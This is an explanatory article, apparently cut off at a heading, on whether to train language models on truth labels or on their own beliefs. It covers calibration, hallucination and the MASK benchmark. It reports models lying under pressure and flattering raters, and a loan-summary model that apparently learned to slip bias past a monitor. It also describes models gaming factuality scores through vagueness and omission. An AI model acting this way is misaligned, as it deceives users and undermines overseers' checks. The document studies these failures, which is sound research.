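# Training language models on truth labels or on their own beliefs

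## What the two training targets are

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of human writing (pretraining), then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions (post-training). During post-training, they have to decide which statements to reward. For factual claims, the two obvious targets are what is true, according to some check outside the model, and what the model itself believes, right or wrong. Both targets reward the same answers when the model's beliefs are correct, but they differ when those beliefs are wrong or when nobody can check the claim.

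### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the standard idealised result of this process, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr). Here r is the answer's reward, e is about 2.718, and β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. If a model gives two answers equally often and one scores one point higher, then with β = 1 that answer's probability rises from 50% to about 73%. An answer that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards, so in this idealised picture the reward only changes the probabilities of answers the model could already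 give.

The reward can come from a program, such as a set of software tests or a proof checker. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", the newest of the main post-training methods. No such program exists for most questions people ask a chatbot, so developers ask people to judge the answers instead. A rater reads two answers to one prompt and marks the better one, producing a preference pair. In Lambert's outline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then has three steps: train a model to follow instructions, use preference pairs to train a reward model that predicts what raters like, and train the first model against the reward model's scores. The usual way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater picks an answer with a one-point lead about 73% of the time. Other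 methods skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

RLHF therefore rewards what raters prefer, which only partly overlaps with what is true. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 preference pairs, had GPT-4 describe each pair on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the raters' choices. Raters tended to prefer answers that were truthful, and also answers that agreed with the user's existing views. Such agreement was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points.

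The effect was weaker and less consistent in a newer study. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers from three preference datasets on how much they agreed with the user, and separately recorded whether agreement was warranted. Preferred answers were more agreeable than their rivals by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points, and ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. Much of the margin came from cases where the user was right. But where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the open platform Chatbot Arena still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in the Community Alignment dataset slightly disfavoured it. What models learn about truth from RLHF seems to depend a good deal on who the raters are and what developers ask them to judge.

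Raters also have to be able to recognise the truth. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment in which human evaluators misjudged 42.9% of answers on a question-answering task before RLHF and 58.5% after. The model had become more convincing but no better at the task.

### Truthfulness, honesty and their neighbours

The standard definitions come from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, and they fit in three lines of logic:

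- Truthful: if the model states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the model states S, then the model believes S.
- Undeluded: if the model believes S, then S is true.

An honest model whose beliefs are accurate is also truthful. But a model that never states anything is perfectly honest and truthful too, so training for either property must also encourage useful answers.

"Belief" here means what the model treats as true and how strongly. Researchers estimate it by sampling many answers, by asking the model for a probability, or by using a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where no such estimate works, which makes it hard to train for. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) allows for uncertainty by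 defining an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable. By that definition, a model that gives its best candidate a 20% probability and states it without a caveat has answered honestly, although most people would call the answer a guess.

A guess is an answer that a model states as fact despite having low confidence in it. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, so about 70% of the claims that a calibrated model puts at 70% are correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured calibration by sorting a model's predictions into ten bins by probability and comparing the average probability in each bin with the share that were right. Calibration is a property of a large set of answers, not of a single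 answer, and it doesn't require much knowledge. A model that says "50%" to every item in a balanced true/false quiz is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone tell which items are true.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported claim presented as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn. Three different dates look like guessing, since a model with a settled wrong belief would tend to give the same wrong date each time, but both kinds of error count as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues blame the guessing on exam-style grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance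 of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Concealment is withholding or denying something that the model represents as true. A model can do it without making a false statement. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) borrow an example from the linguistics literature in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him last night. Mary said only what she believed, so she passes the narrow test of honesty, and Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that the test is too weak. They would call an act honest insofar as it gives the other person reason to trust the speaker to cooperate, which makes evasion and deliberate vagueness dishonest too.

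A broader definition of honesty that also rules out concealment is closer to ordinary usage, but it is much harder to score. The narrow definition only requires comparing a statement with a belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, and it deliberately counts stated falsehoods but not omissions. "Honesty" therefore has the narrow meaning here, and concealment needs a separate check.

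### Four cases

A truth label marks a claim as correct or incorrect and comes from a source outside the model, such as a person, a reference text, a grader that can search the web, or a program. A belief-based signal compares the claim with an estimate of what the model believes. The table shows how each treats a plain factual answer, assuming the labels and the estimate are accurate.

| Model's belief | What it states | Usual name | Truth label | Belief-based signal |
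|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Its belief | Correct, honest answer | Rewards | Rewards |
| Right | Something else | Lie, if meant to mislead | Punishes | Punishes |
| Wrong | Its belief | Sincere mistake | Punishes | Rewards |
| Wrong | Something else | Dishonest answer, occasionally true by luck | Punishes, unless the statement happens to be true | Punishes |

When the model's belief is correct, both targets give the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable model with enough information gives honest answers exactly when it gives truthful ones. But more accurate beliefs do not by themselves make a model's statements more honest. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that the accuracy of beliefs rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall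 (−0.60). Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the correlation does not show that scale causes lying.

The two targets directly conflict when a model states a falsehood it believes. A truth label penalizes this mistake just as it would a lie, because the label depends only on the statement and the facts. In response, the model may correct its belief, or it may learn to say what the labeller will accept while its belief stays the same. Both earn the same reward, and Friedl and colleagues prove that even perfectly correct feedback during training cannot guarantee honesty. A belief-based signal has the opposite fault, since it rewards the false statement for as long as the model believes it.

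### A question the model gets wrong

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. The model assigns a probability of 70% to Sydney, 25% to Canberra and 5% to Melbourne, and it answers in proportion to these beliefs, so it says "Sydney" 70% of the time.

A developer with a truth label gives one point for "Canberra" and zero for any other answer. In the formula above with β = 1, this raises "Canberra" from 25% to about 48% of answers and lowers "Sydney" from 70% to 49%. Harder training would make nearly all answers "Canberra". If the developer instead gives the point for the answer the model believes, "Sydney" rises from 70% to about 86%, although the model has learned nothing about Australia. With preference pairs, the result depends on the rater, and one who also thinks the capital is Sydney will train the model toward "Sydney" too.

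On this question, the truth label is clearly the better target. But if the model learns to say "Canberra" without coming to believe it, it has practiced saying things it considers false. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a similar experiment. The experimenters were teaching models to admit, when asked in a second turn, whether their previous answer had been true. They picked very hard questions that the model got wrong ten times out of ten, with the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time, and then built two training sets.

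In one set, the admissions matched the facts but contradicted the model's belief, so the model learned to disown answers it believed and vouch for answers it didn't. This kind of training usually makes a model more honest in other situations too, but here that effect mostly disappeared. In the other set, the admissions matched the model's belief but contradicted the facts, and much of the effect returned. The training was on admissions rather than first answers, and repeated sampling is only a proxy for belief. Still, the result is direct evidence that a correct label can undermine honesty training when it contradicts what the model believes.

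### Three kinds of training signal

The simplest training signal is a label that marks a claim as true or false. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" is marked right and "Sydney" wrong, however confident the model is. Software tests and fact-checking graders work this way. RLHF approximates this signal only when raters know the correct answer and care whether the model gives it.

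A developer can also use truth labels to score stated confidence. If the model answers "Sydney, 70% sure", its score depends on both the stated probability and whether the answer is right. The Brier score, for instance, is a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Sydney is wrong, so the penalty is 0.49 at 70% and would have been 1 at 100%. If the model is right on 70% of the questions where it has this level of confidence, stating "70%" gives an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for "50%" and 0.30 for "100%". The Brier score is called a proper scoring rule because stating the real frequency minimizes the average penalty.

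This needs a truth label for every question, even though the model is reporting its own confidence. If the model is right on only 40% of the questions where it feels 70% sure, it should say 40%, and finding that number requires a record of which answers were right. Most methods that teach a model to say "I don't know" also need truth labels. To measure what the model knows, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, sample several answers to each question and count how many are correct. If the share is high enough, they train the model to answer, in some variants with a phrase such as "I'm about 90% confident". Otherwise they train it to decline. On the Australian question, about a quarter of the samples would be correct, so with any threshold above that the model would learn to say that it doesn't know, even though it has a fairly firm false belief.

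The remaining signals come from the model itself. A developer can reward claims in which the model is confident, or claims that a probe classifies as believed by the model. A coherence objective rewards answers or labels that fit together. If the model gave 70% to "Sydney is the capital" and 60% to "Canberra is the capital", a coherence objective would penalise the pair, because the claims cannot both be true and the probabilities add up to more than 100%. This objective needs no truth labels, so developers can use it on questions that no human can answer. However, it would not penalise false beliefs that are consistent with each other, such as 70% for Sydney, 25% for Canberra and 5% for Melbourne, which add up to 100%.

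### Where the distinction came from

The distinction in its present form dates from 2021, when people had GPT-3 in mind. Evans and colleagues wanted standards that an outsider could enforce, and they chose truthfulness over honesty partly for practical reasons. An evaluator can check a statement against the world, but it was unclear whether the models of the time had beliefs at all, and a developer could evade an honesty rule by building a system too opaque to interpret. Because nobody knows every truth, they settled on a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false.

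They also had a deeper objection, which they called strategic delusion. If a model is rewarded for a false statement but must believe whatever it says, it can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues have since answered that this only defeats the thin definition of honesty. They imagine a detective who takes a pill that makes him believe the earth is flat, so that he can pass a flat-earth society's lie detector test. He sincerely says that the earth is flat, but he took the pill in order to deceive, so the whole plan is dishonest. This seems right as philosophy, but it does little to help someone design a reward, because a signal that compares a statement with the speaker's current belief would still give the detective full reward.

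In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues studied whether models had usable knowledge of their own limits. They used "honesty" as an umbrella term for truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge and more, which is one reason the vocabulary is still muddled. They trained their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, to predict the probability that it could answer a given question, using its record of right and wrong answers as the target. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly. The prediction rose to 78% when the researchers added the relevant Wikipedia article to the prompt.

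Kadavath and colleagues tested whether these estimates reflected the model or only the difficulty of the question. They compared two models with different training data on questions that only one of them could answer. Each model was roughly six percentage points more confident on the questions only it could answer, so the estimates carried some information about the particular model, though not a lot. Kadavath and colleagues also noted that their method could not separate "the truth" from "what humans say", a limit that applies to truth labels generally.

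## Telling a mistake from a guess and from a lie

A model may give a false answer because it believes it, because it has no firm view and picks something plausible, or because it believes one thing and states another. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, and a truth label marks all three as wrong. They need different remedies, since better information helps a model with false beliefs but not one that already has the right answer and says something else. A developer therefore needs some estimate of what the model believed before choosing a training target.

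To find out why the model says Sydney is the capital of Australia, a developer could ask it for the capital twenty times, in separate conversations with nothing at stake. If it says "Sydney" every time, it is probably mistaken. If its answers vary among Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne, it is guessing. If it says "Canberra" every time but agrees with a user who insists on Sydney, it has contradicted its own belief, which is at least part of what makes a lie. Any of these conclusions could be wrong.

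### Three ways to estimate a belief

Asking the same question repeatedly works because models write with some randomness. At each step, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws unlikely words. The developer sets the temperature above zero, collects several new answers, and calculates the share that match the original. If two of three new answers match, the agreement score is 2/3. This method works on any model that accepts questions, even if its internals are secret.

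Agreement between samples can mislead when a model repeats something for reasons other than belief. If post-training taught a model to deny that it can do something, every sample will contain the denial, and the agreement score will be as high as for a sincere answer. The developer also needs a rule for when two answers match, since "JFK" and "President Kennedy" should count as the same. The score is also coarse, because three samples allow only four values.

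Asking the model for a probability takes less compute than sampling several answers. The developer can request the probability along with the answer, or show the model its finished answer in a new call and ask how likely it is to be true, which is called P(True). A stated probability can distinguish 60% confidence from 90%, which is hard to do with three samples. But the probability is also text the model generates. It may reflect how people in the training data talk about confidence, or a habit that raters liked. A model that lies about an answer can also lie about its confidence.

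A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, so it doesn't depend on the model's statements about itself. This activity consists of long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes a sentence. To build a probe, a developer runs plainly true and plainly false statements through the model and records the activity at one layer. The developer then fits the classifier, often p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the recorded list of numbers, w is a list of weights, b is an offset, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any total into a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means finding weights that give the true statements a high p and the false ones a low p. The developer can then apply the probe to new statements.

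The probe learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples, which could be the model's belief, how familiar a sentence is, or whether most people would agree with it. The developer also has to assume that the model believes the statements labeled true and disbelieves the others. Using a probe as a training reward adds the risk that the model learns to fool it.

### A test on trivia questions

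*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods that need no access to a model's internals. The researchers gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 100 questions from TriviaQA, a public collection of general-knowledge questions with reference answers. Each model gave a short answer and its confidence in that answer, rated P(True) for the answer in a second call, and then answered the question three more times from scratch. The researchers dropped one question, on the origin of French fries, because its answer was disputed. Of the remaining 99, DeepSeek got nine wrong and Sonnet got eight wrong.

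The table shows how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A signal no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
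| P(True), asked afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

Asking for a confidence number worked surprisingly well. Agreement worked much less well, even though it took three extra calls, and averaging it with stated confidence gave no reliable gain. These figures are rough because each model made so few errors and both found the questions fairly easy.

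Agreement did badly mainly because the models repeated their errors. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three new samples gave the same wrong answer. Even if every right answer had full agreement, DeepSeek's four repeated errors would tie with them, so its AUROC could be at most about 0.78. Its actual AUROC was 0.765. Sonnet's could be as high as 0.875, so repeated errors explain only part of its shortfall.

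This is a failure if the goal is to catch errors, but it is partly what a method for estimating beliefs should do, since a model that gives the same wrong answer four times probably isn't picking at random. Still, the stated confidence doesn't fully fit the idea that these errors are firm beliefs. An AUROC of 0.956 is high enough that DeepSeek's four repeated errors must, on average, have had lower stated confidence than about 90% of its right answers.

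The two ways of asking for a number also gave different results. DeepSeek's P(True) ranked answers well but was badly underconfident, averaging 0.776 when the model was right 91% of the time. Meyer and colleagues then kept the answers fixed and changed only the wording of the confidence question, for example by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong and subtracting it from one. Scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. If a developer trained a model to abstain below 0.8, rephrasing the question would therefore flip up to 9% of the training examples.

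Some of the truth labels were wrong. Automatic matching against TriviaQA's reference answers initially marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers and 12 of Sonnet's as errors. When the researchers read them all, they found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were correct. In one case, the matcher had rejected "Hazell" because the reference answer was "James Hazell". In another, the reference answer gave the tennis player Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam titles, but the model's answer of eight was right. A confident correct answer that is labeled wrong looks the same as a confident hallucination, so bad labels can make a well-calibrated model seem overconfident.

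Longer text was even harder to label. DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim, and Sonnet checked the claims against Wikipedia. Sonnet marked 20 of the 100 claims as contradicted by the article, but the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts. The remaining five had an average confidence of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for supported claims, and one of the five had a confidence of at least 0.90. Five errors are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that confidence scores won't reliably identify false claims.

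### How accuracy hides guessing

Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, is the usual main score for factual knowledge. It counts a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", so training and testing models on it encourages them to guess. Kalai and colleagues show what accuracy leaves out by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table are computed from their figures.

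| SimpleQA result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of everything not right | 33% | 99% |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 46% | 24% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model, but when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 99% of the time, against 33% for the newer model. For every hundred questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more and got two more right. If the two models know roughly the same things, which is only an approximation, those extra attempts succeeded about 4% of the time.

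The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes the same kind of ratio as a "hallucination rate" for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its benchmark of factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions. Version 1.1 came out in October 2026 and dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it and older figures are not comparable. Results also depend on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

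| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate, v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| LFM3-1.7B | None listed | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |

The two GPT figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026). By then GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the benchmark, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so it combined very broad knowledge with a strong tendency to answer questions beyond that knowledge.

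Gemini 4 Carbon shows why the setting matters. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives its late-October launch results at high effort. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, puts the rate reported at launch at 11%. The v1.1 leaderboard gives 4% at medium effort. Someone comparing Carbon with another model could accurately quote either number.

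A model can have a high hallucination rate and still give few wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, got 79% of the questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is roughly 57% of the 21% it failed to get right, and this share is its hallucination rate. A model that knew much less could give users more wrong answers even with a far lower rate.

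A model that knows little can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B is tiny by current standards, and its 8% was among the three lowest rates on the leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues explain that a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in the language, while a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough.

Artificial Analysis describes its rate as a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know. But the formula counts every wrong answer, including errors that the model firmly believes. If even a few of the wrong answers are like the ones DeepSeek repeated in every sample, the true guessing rate is lower than the published figure. Separating guesses from believed errors would require estimating, for each wrong answer, whether the model believed it.

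### How MASK measures lying

Detecting a lie requires two observations, what the model believes and what it says when it has a reason to say something else. The MASK benchmark collects both. Ren and colleagues had people write about 1,500 scenarios in which a false statement would serve some purpose, such as a press release that would read better without an awkward fact. Each scenario concerns a proposition with a known answer. One example is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test then runs as follows:

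1. The model receives the scenario, called the pressure prompt, and writes its response.
2. The researchers ask the model about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions about related details.
3. A second language model reads all the answers and records which position, if any, each one takes. A phrase like "some people say" counts as taking no position.
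4. A program compares the positions. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, or the model says it doesn't know, the result is "no belief". If the response under pressure avoids the issue, the result is an evasion. If the response contradicts a consistent belief, it is a lie.

Truth labels play no part in the honesty score. The researchers use them separately, to check whether the belief was accurate.

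Lying was common among the models of early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of scenarios, GPT-4o in 44.5%, DeepSeek-V3 in 53.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. None of the leading models gave a clearly honest answer in more than 46% of cases. In the cases that were neither lies nor honest answers, the model evaded the question or had no belief about the answer. Starting the prompt with an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty scores of two older Llama models by about 12 and 9 points, which suggests that at least some of the false statements did not come from ignorance.

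Larger models had more accurate beliefs but lower honesty scores, which may be partly due to the scoring method. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a case with "no belief" counts the same as an honest answer. Larger models answered the neutral questions more consistently, so they had more beliefs to contradict and more cases that could count as lies.

Ren and colleagues checked the procedure in two ways. They labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic results 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o follow-up questions designed to remove the pressure, and recorded whether it said that its earlier statement was false. In cases where the benchmark had marked the model as clearly honest or lying, these self-reports matched the benchmark's label 83.6% of the time.

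### Why a known lie is hard to label

MASK's definition of a lie includes an intent to make someone believe the false statement. The benchmark doesn't test for that intent in each case because its designers tried to build it into the scenarios. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), three researchers at Google DeepMind, think this step is much harder than it looks. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that showing a lie detector for models works would require examples that everyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field doesn't have them.

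Lies are hard to identify partly because misleading behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has given its owner a false belief, but it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. An observer could check whether the dog changes its behaviour when the owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice, and it probably learned to respond to the name without planning to mislead her.

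In a subtler case, a model summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. The summaries alone are not enough to tell whether it was planning to get past the monitor or had acquired a habit of writing harshly about some groups.

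Roleplay causes a different ambiguity, because a novelist who writes a lying character isn't lying. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House after an incident, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions describing its rigid posture and steady voice, and assured the president that all was well. MASK's rules would mark this answer as dishonest, though it reads like fiction.

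Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether MASK's prompts looked like ones they would meet in real use. The larger and newer models mostly judged them unconvincing, and much less plausible than a set of prompts from real applications. Asked to guess each prompt writer's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety or machine learning researcher. Direct questions like these may make a model suspicious, so the answers don't prove that it had noticed anything odd while responding to MASK. They still weaken GPT-4o's self-reports as evidence, because a model that had been playing a role would also say afterwards that its earlier statements were untrue.

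Despite this objection, MASK's labels seem reasonable for measuring how readily a model produces usable falsehoods. If someone publishes a false press release written by a model, it deceives readers whether or not the model treated the job as fiction. The labels are much less suitable for training or testing a detector of deceptive intent, because the detector might learn to recognise acting instead.

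A prompt can also change what the model believes, so that it sincerely contradicts its earlier answers. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, in its instructions, that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then maintained that it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. It doesn't seem to have been simply obeying, because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. After MASK prompts, by contrast, a request to stop roleplaying almost always brought back its normal identity. Anyone who compared Gemini's usual answer about its identity with its answer as Qwen would record a lie, but it may be more accurate to say that the prompt gave Gemini a false belief.

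One approach is to ignore intent and look only for known falsehoods, which are statements that contradict what the model believes. This matches the narrow definition of honesty, and a perfect detector of known falsehoods would catch every outright lie, along with much harmless fiction. But this approach still depends on estimating what the model believes. For example, a model that learns to give a wrong answer after a trigger phrase may still believe the right answer, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

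Another option is to read the model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it plans to deceive, its answer can usually be labeled a lie. But these labels miss any deception the model doesn't write down, and a probe trained on them may learn to detect talk about deception rather than deception itself.

To find out what a model believes, researchers mostly ask it the same question in several wordings and check that the answers agree. This check doesn't work in the most important cases, where a model is keeping up a lie, because its false answers will also agree. Researchers then have to rely on what the model says in some other setting and assume that it holds the same belief in both, which the Qwen experiment gives them reason to doubt.

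### Whether models have beliefs stable enough to measure

All of this assumes that models have beliefs to measure. Ren and colleagues define a belief as an answer that a model gives without pressure and that fits its answers to related questions. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also send a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the French capital. They cite evidence that models carry information of this sort internally. A model trained on the board game Othello keeps track of the board, and Llama 2 models have structured representations of places and dates. They also found that larger models pass MASK's consistency checks more often, so beliefs in this sense seem to become easier to measure as models grow.

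The evidence against stable beliefs comes mostly from more unusual questions. One line of instructions changed Gemini's view of its own identity. In the TriviaQA experiment, stated confidence also changed with the wording of the question, even though the answer stayed the same. A model may therefore have a settled answer without settled confidence in it.

For plain facts in neutral conversations, saying "the model believes X" is useful because it predicts what the model will say elsewhere. The description is much less reliable for questions about the model itself, scenarios that look staged, and the exact strength of a belief. In unclear cases, MASK sensibly records "no belief" and does not count the answer as a lie. A developer who trains on belief estimates can similarly compare statements with beliefs only where several estimates agree. Where fresh samples vary widely or confidence is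 low, rewarding "I don't know" is probably more useful.

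## Rewarding answers that pass a fact-check

When an outside source can settle a question, a developer can reward true answers without estimating the model's beliefs. The developer still has to decide how to check an answer and what reward to give "I don't know". How the developer handles claims that the checker cannot settle also matters a great deal, because a model can learn to prefer them.

### Checking short answers

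For short factual questions, a grader compares the model's answers with reference answers collected by the developer. The grader can be a simple program that looks for matching text. Such programs reject some correct answers, as in the trivia test, so researchers often use a second language model instead. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared both kinds of grader with carefully checked labels on 240 replies. The language model's grades matched the labels 97.1% of the time, and the program's grades matched them 83.8% of the time.

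When a reference answer is wrong, even a good grader will reward the model being trained for repeating the mistake. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites an audit of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for models, that found errors in about 6.5% of questions on average and in 57% of those on virology.

### Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography can contain dozens of claims, and a single mark for the whole text would not show which ones were wrong. *FActScore* (Min and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard solution, which is to split the text into "atomic facts", statements that each make a single claim, and check each one. Min and colleagues asked models for biographies. A language model made a first attempt at splitting each biography, and human annotators corrected it. Other annotators set aside claims that had nothing to do with the person and checked the rest against Wikipedia.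 The score is the share of the checked claims that Wikipedia supports.

Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes and taught at Oxford. The sentence makes four claims, about her birthplace, birth year, prizes and job. Wikipedia supports the first three, so the score is 75%. The three models that Min and colleagues tested scored 42.5%, 58.3% and 71.5%.

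Human checking costs too much for most training. Min and colleagues paid annotators $15 to $25 an hour, and each biography cost $4 to check, or roughly 10 to 16 minutes of work. At that price, a small reinforcement learning run that samples eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts would need $32,000 for its 8,000 checks.

Automatic checkers are cheaper but make more mistakes. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compares such checkers with human judgements on 786 claims. The automated version of FActScore cost about two cents and took about 40 seconds per response, but it agreed with people on only 70% of claims. SAFE, which runs five web searches per claim, agreed on 84% but cost 49 cents and took almost 29 minutes per response. FActScore did worse mainly because it relied on preset Wikipedia pages, while the human judges could use the whole internet. A model trained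 to score well on FActScore would lose points for true facts missing from those pages, and would probably learn to leave them out.

Checking claims separately can also miss errors in how they fit together. If a model blends two people with the same name into one biography, each claim may be true of one of them. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a stricter score that groups the claims by person and checks each group against one person's Wikipedia page.

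### Raising the score without knowing more

*OpenFActScore* (2025) calls FActScore "essentially a precision-based measure". The score is the share of stated claims that are supported, so omissions don't lower it. A biography with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, scores 80%, while one with two claims, both supported, scores 100%. Training on this score therefore gives a model an incentive to write less. The model can also raise its score by being vague, since "born in the nineteenth century" is a safer claim than "born in 1867".

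A developer can discourage short answers by rewarding the number of supported claims. If each supported claim adds a point and each unsupported claim subtracts one, the long biography earns 12 points and the short one earns two. But the model could then pad its answers with trivial truths, such as the fact that Curie lived in Europe, so the grader would also have to judge whether each claim is worth stating.

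Vagueness is harder to deal with because it is sometimes honest. Kalai and colleagues contrast a bluff such as "September 30" with the answer "Sometime in autumn". If a model knows only the season, the vague answer reports exactly what it believes. If it knows the date but gives only the season because vague claims are safer, it is withholding information. The answer gets the same truth label in both cases, so telling them apart requires some estimate of what the model knew.

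### When guessing pays

For a single question, the developer sets three payoffs: c for a correct answer, a for abstaining and w for a wrong answer. Suppose the model's best answer has probability q of being correct. If it answers, it earns c with probability q and w the rest of the time, so its expected payoff is qc + (1 − q)w. Answering pays when this is greater than a. As long as c is greater than w, rearranging gives

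q > (a − w)/(c − w).

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold. Consider a model with 30% confidence in its best answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the threshold is zero. Guessing has an expected payoff of 0.3 and abstaining earns nothing, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer instead costs one point, the threshold rises to (0 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 50%. A guess is now worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and the model should abstain. Larger penalties raise the threshold further:

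| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only above | Expected payoff of a guess at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 |

Rewarding abstention has the same effect as penalising errors. If abstaining scores 0.75 and a wrong answer scores 0, the threshold is again 75%.

The formula assumes that the model's confidence is accurate, but the actual reward depends on the facts. In the earlier Australian example, the model was 70% confident in Sydney, which is above a 50% threshold, so by its own estimate it should answer. But "Sydney" loses a point every time and "I don't know" loses nothing, so training on this question favours abstaining over the wrong answer. Across many questions, a model can learn to abstain on topics where it has been overconfident. This makes it more reliable, but it will sometimes say "I don't know" about something it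 firmly and wrongly believes.

### Why accuracy tests may sustain hallucination

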